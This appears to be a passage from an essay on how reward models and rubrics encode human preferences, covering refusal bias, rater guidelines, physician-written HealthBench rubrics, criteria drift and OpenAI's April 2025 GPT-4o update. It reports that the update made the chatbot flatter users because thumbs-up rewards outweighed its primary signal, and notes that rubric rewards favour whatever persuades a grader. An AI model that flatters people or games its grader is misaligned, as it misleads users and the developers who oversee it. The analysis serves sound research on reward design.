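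A tester could check whether a reward model has learned to reward refusal or an apologetic phrase by having it score four answers to a request for a stranger's home address. Two answers would refuse and two would reveal the address, with an apology in one of each pair. A model that has learned to reward refusal should score both refusals above both disclosures. If it has learned to reward the phrase, it will score the apologetic disclosure above the plain refusal. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on this part of the data, so their result leaves both possibilities open. The test assumes that an apology should make no difference, although some people may prefer a polite refusal to a curt one.

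This uncertainty also affects the Arena experiment, because it used the same safety questions. Reversing votes against refusals may have raised the reward model's score by teaching it to recognise requests that it should refuse, or partly just by teaching it to favour answers that begin with "I'm sorry".

UNMASK also found that in the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, answers containing the name of a Harry Potter school house were more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise in the annotation of that topic. But if a question asks for the name of a house, a house name is the right answer, so the pattern may not be noise.

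### How a mechanism becomes a bias

An audit can also examine the reward model directly. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. Each explanation names a specific behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. The paper tests the explanation by adding that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. Training the language model to produce more explanations like those that passed raised the pass rate from between 25% and 40% to between 38% and 48%, depending on the models involved.

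Passing the test shows that a behaviour changes the score, and both "gives the correct answer" and "uses bold headings" could pass. In a separate step, He and colleagues select as candidate biases the behaviours that "appear unrelated to substantive response quality". They then add each selected behaviour to answers that people had rejected, keep the pairs in which the preferred answer is still substantively better, and retrain the reward model to prefer that answer.

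### What an audit can correct

Audits are most useful when an entry in the list depends on a mistaken belief about the raters. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, which might lead a developer to list the topic as a fault. Movva and colleagues doubted that the annotators were hostile to it, because 75% of them described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. They read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The annotators seem to have been marking answers down for irrelevance, so a better entry would favour relevance to the question and leave sustainability out. A reward model trained on the raw votes might penalise the topic even when someone asks about it.

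The disagreement over Arena's refusals doesn't have to involve this kind of mistake. Two developers could read the same pairs, accept every figure in the audit and still disagree about whether a chatbot should write sexual roleplay for an adult. With more votes, they could estimate more precisely how many people want it, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that they still couldn't determine from the votes whether those people's approval should count.

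## Guidelines, rubrics and one deployment failure: lists taken from the task definition

A dispute like the one over sexual roleplay is easier to settle when the chatbot has a particular job. A company that runs a homework tutor doesn't have to decide what adults in general may ask of a chatbot, because roleplay isn't part of tutoring. This suggests taking the relevance list from the definition of the task.

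Length shows the appeal of taking the list from the task definition. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue and gets two answers with the same content, one with 80 extra words of padding. Most people would call length a frame here, because whatever is wrong with the padding is not the word count itself. But if the same person asks for a summary in exactly 100 words, a 180-word answer fails, however good its content. Length is now reason-relevant, and the request also determines the direction, since a 60-word summary should be longer and a 180-word one shorter. The length penalties that developers use in training cannot make this distinction, because they penalize every token whatever the user asked for.

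Neither presupposition nor readmission is a problem here. The user set the length limit before any answer existed, so nobody's approval influenced it, and a tester can apply it without knowing which summaries are good. She only has to assume that people who ask for a certain length should get it.

Most requests determine much less. Medical experts wrote answers for *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about women's health. Their answers averaged 94 words, while chatbots typically write 200 to 500. The experts may be brief because short answers serve patients better, or because clinicians are busy. The task of answering a patient's question is compatible with either explanation.

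### Filling in "helpful"

Developers usually describe the task to raters with words such as "helpful" or "good". Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term that many groups can support because it has no fixed meaning. They sort datasets by whether the designers name specific qualities, such as honesty, or ask only which output is better, and by whether the designers define their terms or leave raters to interpret them. The table gives some of their examples.

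| Data | What raters judged | How the term got its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early assistant data | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Mostly left to the crowdworkers |
| Stanford Human Preferences | "Helpfulness" | Upvotes on Reddit, with no definition |
| OpenAI's summaries | Which summary is good | It keeps the essence and purpose of the original; raters also judged quality given the length |
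| DeepMind's GopherCite | Which answer is good | Among other things, answers that "make you read less are better" |

In the first two rows, each rater uses her own idea of what helps. Kirk and colleagues warn that asking only for the better output may encourage raters to take shortcuts, such as going by length. A list drawn from such data still reflects length, even though the designers said the task was to judge helpfulness. In the last two rows, the designers avoid this by deciding how length should count. One instruction asks raters to allow for length, and the other counts brevity as a merit. Both are reasonable ways to define a good output, and each implies how to judge two outputs that differ only in length.

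Kirk and colleagues accept that some terms need no definition. They cite a Polish reference work of 1745 that defines a horse by saying that everyone can see what a horse is, and they think length is similarly uncontroversial. Measuring length is uncontroversial, but raters who agree on the word count can still disagree about whether it should matter.

The framework extends a distinction drawn by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own beliefs, while under prescriptive instructions they apply one belief that the designers have written down. The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

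| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' κ corrects for agreement by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the first group, the expected chance agreement was about 67%.

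The second row suggests that a brief definition of the task will not supply the list. Annotators who read the short definition agreed no more than those who gave their personal views, and Röttger and colleagues think they were still applying their own views. The detailed guidelines produced high agreement, but their writers had already made the decisions that a relevance list requires. The high κ shows that people can apply such decisions consistently, but guidelines to favour confident answers might have produced the same κ.

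Prescriptive instructions also interfere with the reason-sensitivity test. If the tester gives raters the list and tells them to follow it, a rater can pass just by following instructions, without caring about any of the listed reasons. To learn what the rater herself approves of, the tester has to use descriptive instructions, which ask for her own judgment, and not show her the list.

Outsiders can read written guidelines and object to them, but the guidelines are never complete. Röttger and colleagues mention that a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, and say that even with detailed rules, annotators have to use personal judgment on some entries. According to Kirk and colleagues, Google gave raters of its LaMDA chatbot fairly detailed instructions but also asked them to use their common sense.

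### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric defines the task separately for each request as a list of criteria with points attached. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to grade chatbots on conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, for important behaviours such as recognising an emergency.

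To see how a rubric works, suppose a parent writes that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. An invented rubric might have these entries:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to get medical care immediately | +10 |
| Asks about feeding and breathing | +4 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Suggests waiting a few days | −8 |

The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, which total 16 here. An answer that tells her in plain language to go to hospital, but asks no questions, gets 12/16, or 75%. One that tells her to go and asks the questions, but uses jargon, gets 14/16, or about 88%. A rubric is a relevance list with weights. The criteria with points are reasons, and the sign of the points shows whether each one counts for or against the answer. Everything else is a frame, including a confident tone, which earns no points here because no criterion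 mentions it.

Most of these entries are well founded. Physicians know from patient outcomes that a feverish newborn needs urgent care, so that entry does not depend on whether anyone approves of the answer. The weight on plain language has no comparable basis, and raising it from 2 points to 5 would make the plain answer win by 15 points to 14. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench for having physicians assign weights without a transparent rationale, and derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. This gives the medical entries a firmer source, but guidelines about treating a disease are less likely to specify how friendly or long a chatbot's answer should be.

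Lists can differ even in which features they include, and formatting is an example. *WHBench* counts it as a minor reason for approval, deducting one point when an answer fails a formatting criterion and five when it fails a safety criterion. In RM-Bench, the earlier benchmark with attractively formatted wrong answers, formatting is a distraction.

HealthBench's validation mostly concerns how to apply the criteria. Physicians supplied 60,896 grades for 29,511 responses, marking whether each response met a consensus criterion. Arora and colleagues compared these grades with those of GPT-4.1, the language model that grades the benchmark, and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. This measure averages the grader's performance on "met" and "not met", with 1 as perfect agreement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on a sample of 6,200 grades and got 0.707. The grader therefore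 agrees moderately well with physicians about whether a response does what a criterion describes. The comparison doesn't test whether a good response should do it, and for that HealthBench relies on the judgment of the physicians who wrote the criteria.

Developers can save the physicians' time by asking a language model to write the rubric. If the task definition determined the list, different models should write similar rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work by Siro and colleagues in which each model's rubrics were consistent with one another but differed considerably from those of other models. It also cites a case in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of automated judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. These results may only show that models are poor at writing rubrics, but they don't support the idea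 that the task definition alone determines the list.

Rubric scores can also replace a reward model's scores in training. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites one such proposal, *Rubrics as Rewards*, for extending reinforcement learning beyond domains where answers can be verified. Training on rubric scores rewards anything that persuades the grader that a criterion is met.

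How closely graders follow the written criterion therefore matters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of the criterion without changing the response. The automated verdict flipped as expected in only 16.8% of pairs with Google's Gemma and 32.2% with Meta's LLaMA. The paper treats every other case as a failure, which may be too strict. An answer that never mentions hospital fails both "advises going to hospital" and "advises against going to hospital", so a correct grader would give the same verdict twice. Still, a grader that usually keeps its verdict may be responding to its general impression of the answer.

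People given written criteria can still merge them into a few overall judgments, as human evaluators did in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025). The depth of an answer and the number of references influenced their satisfaction even when the answer's credibility was doubtful.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubrics made automated judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

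### Criteria that change as people grade

So far we have assumed that somebody can write the list before seeing the outputs, as the test requires. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners try something similar with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a task and then has the user mark outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen generates several automated checks, some in code and some that call a language model, and keeps the one that best matches the user's marks.

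The task was to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. The same five participants showed both forms of drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

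The task included a specific instruction not to extract hashtags as entities, but participants disagreed about what it meant. One thought "#Nike" should not produce an entry for Nike at all, while another wanted the entry without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same code, which checked for the symbol and so matched only the second reading. A third participant, unsure whether such entries were acceptable, said it was "hard to know until you see it".

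The hashtag case looks like learning. The outputs exposed a question the instructions had left open, and a tester would want to discover it before fixing her list. The change to the proper-noun rule is more worrying, because the participants relaxed the standard after seeing what the model tended to produce. They may have realised that "all" was too strict, or they may have become used to the model's mistakes. In the second case, the outputs under evaluation had influenced the list, which is a form of readmission. Consistency would not have been a reliable sign of good judgment either, since one participant twice reported giving a bad grade only to match earlier grades.

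A study of nine developers working mostly on one task cannot show how common drift is. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not have stopped it, but the study was too short to test this. They compare their participants to judges in court, whose criteria never completely settle because new cases keep arriving.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for drift among subject experts. Five dietitians and five maths teachers wrote criteria for three requests in their field, first after reading only the request and then after reading three chatbot answers to it. Ten lay users who had received dietary or tutoring help did the same. The table shows the average number of criteria of some kinds that the experts wrote or revised at each stage.

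| Experts and kind of criterion | Before seeing answers | After seeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians: dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Dietitians: easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Dietitians: visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Maths teachers: visual formatting | 0 | 1.8 |

None of the experts mentioned formatting until they saw formatted answers. One dietitian then asked for a bulleted list of foods beneath the recommendations. Lay users had asked for good formatting from the start. Several experts also added criteria about encouragement after reading answers with an encouraging tone.

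Szymanski and colleagues are more concerned about this shift in the experts than in the lay users, because the experts had already stated criteria based on their knowledge. But seeing the outputs could also make an expert stricter. When an answer recommended the paleo diet, one dietitian added a criterion that forbade it. Readable advice may also be easier to follow, in which case the answers reminded the experts of a good reason to value readability. The experiment had no group that spent the extra time thinking without seeing any answers, so the experts might have thought of some of the new criteria anyway.

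A tester could show half of the experts plain answers and the other half formatted versions of the same answers. If only the second half listed formatting as a merit, they would have done so because of the answers they saw. The tester could also let the experts revise their list on one batch of outputs, then fix the list and run the test on another batch. That would satisfy the requirement to fix the list beforehand, although a habit common to both batches, such as using bullet points, could still influence the list.

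A study over a longer period suggests that the weights are fairly stable. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, usually a few weeks apart, without telling them that one idea would appear both times. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a 0-to-10 scale, which could be due to chance. Individual ratings were only moderately reliable, with a coefficient of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. But the relative importance researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed about the same.

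This is compatible with the evidence of drift, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the eight qualities and participants could not add to them. Together the studies suggest that people may weigh a given set of criteria fairly steadily but can still be influenced about which criteria belong in the set.

### A written standard beside an approval signal

Chatbot developers publish general standards of this kind for their own products. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The Decoder, a news site, reported in early 2025 that under a new version, models should avoid flattery and act as a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise".

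Appeals to emotion are harder to classify than flattery. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude allows Claude to influence people's beliefs through such appeals if they are accurate and relevant. This seems right, since a chatbot that tells a smoker how his death would affect his children is appealing to emotion but also giving him a good reason to stop. However, anyone using the rule to draw up a list of relevant features must decide which appeals are relevant, which is what the list was meant to settle.

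OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows that even an uncontroversial entry can have little effect. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days after users complained that it flattered them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it starts from the principles in the Model Spec and teaches models to apply them partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that for this update it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

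In a longer account, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

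This can happen without any change to the standard itself. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan, and the primary signal gives a candid reply 6 points and a flattering one 5. Half of users would give the candid reply a thumbs-up, compared with 90% for the flattering one. If training adds w points multiplied by the share of thumbs-up, the flattering reply gets the higher total when 0.4w is greater than 1, which means any w above 2.5, even though the primary signal still scores the candid reply higher.

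The checks before release had similar weaknesses. In small trials called A/B tests, OpenAI gave some users the new model and compared the results, using thumbs-up ratings among other measures. If flattery raises approval, it also raises the score on such a test, so the test could not have exposed it. OpenAI also has people try out each model in what it calls "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report in an AI newsletter, testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none that mentioned sycophancy. Some said the model seemed slightly "off", but the good A/B test results persuaded the company to launch it.

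We can learn little from this case about whether the Model Spec had the right entry, since hardly anyone defended the flattery. The Model Spec included the entry, but the testers' instructions did not, and the new training signal worked against it. We can't be confident that the thumbs-up ratings alone were to blame, because OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed and does not report what would have happened if it had removed one of them.

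OpenAI responded in part by giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could catch flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent. But long-term satisfaction is also a form of approval, and someone who never discovers that her business plan was bad may remain satisfied.

### Checks by program, and standards by negotiation

One way to avoid depending on anyone's approval is to choose tasks that a program can check. A program can count words, run code, or compare a spreadsheet with the correct one. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study preferred such checks for formats, counts and forbidden phrases, and liked being able to read the code. For less precise criteria, they used language models.

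Few of the criteria in ordinary rubrics seem suitable for mechanical checking. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a language model edited the rubrics for three datasets and could assign any criterion to a mechanical checker able to handle it. It assigned none of the 75 separate criteria, which included the 34 consensus categories from HealthBench. A more determined programmer might have found checkers for some, but probably not for criteria about appropriate caution or depth.

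Even where checks are possible, they can miss much of what people dislike. In another experiment, Shankar and colleagues graded all the outputs for two tasks themselves and then ran EvalGen's checks.

| Task | Checks | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract facts from medical calls | Word count, required fields, no personal details | 33% | 10% |
| Describe products for sale | Word count, no links, format, no negative reviews | 73% | 39% |

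The checks for personal details and negative reviews used a language model, and the others were ordinary code. Each set of checks was reasonable, but the first set missed two thirds of the outputs the researchers considered bad. Similarly, a summary can have exactly the 100 words requested and still misrepresent the original, so word count belongs on the list for that request but can't be the only item.

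Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look to a broader source, the standards of an AI system's social role, and want everyone with a stake in that role to negotiate those standards. They also criticise current practice for confusing a judgment about whether an output meets a particular norm with an overall preference for that output. A rater might enjoy a tutor that does her homework and still judge it a bad tutor.

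A chatbot's role settles some disputes that a request leaves open. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, a student needed a hint for an equation. One teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, whereas a language model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps. If the chatbot is a tutor, the teacher has a good case, because a tutor is supposed to help students work things out. The complete breakdown would be better for an engineer who only needs the solution.

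Negotiation brings in people with different interests, which may help expose a shared influence. Students might like a tutor that always sounds certain, but their teachers, who see the mistakes in the homework, have a reason to object. The parties could also reach a fair agreement without anyone claiming to know which approvals are correct. The list's authority would then come from their agreement, and a rater who failed the test would have departed from standards the parties accepted. Her approval might still be genuine by her own standards, especially if she took no part in the negotiations.

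Framing can still affect the negotiators, because somebody has to draft the proposals, choose the examples and decide what happens if the talks fail. People who would accept a rule that the tutor "lets students finish the problem" might reject one that it "withholds the answer". Like Hume's critics, negotiators may also agree on a word such as "helpful" but disagree about which real outputs it describes. Negotiating over examples would reveal some of these disagreements, but the examples would also shape the criteria, as they did for the dietitians.

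A cautious organiser could present each proposed rule to separate groups in different wordings and keep only the rules that every group accepts. She would first have to decide which wordings express the same rule. If one wording told a tutor to withhold the answer, a teacher could object that it doesn't match the others, because the tutor might never reveal the answer, even after the student has tried everything.
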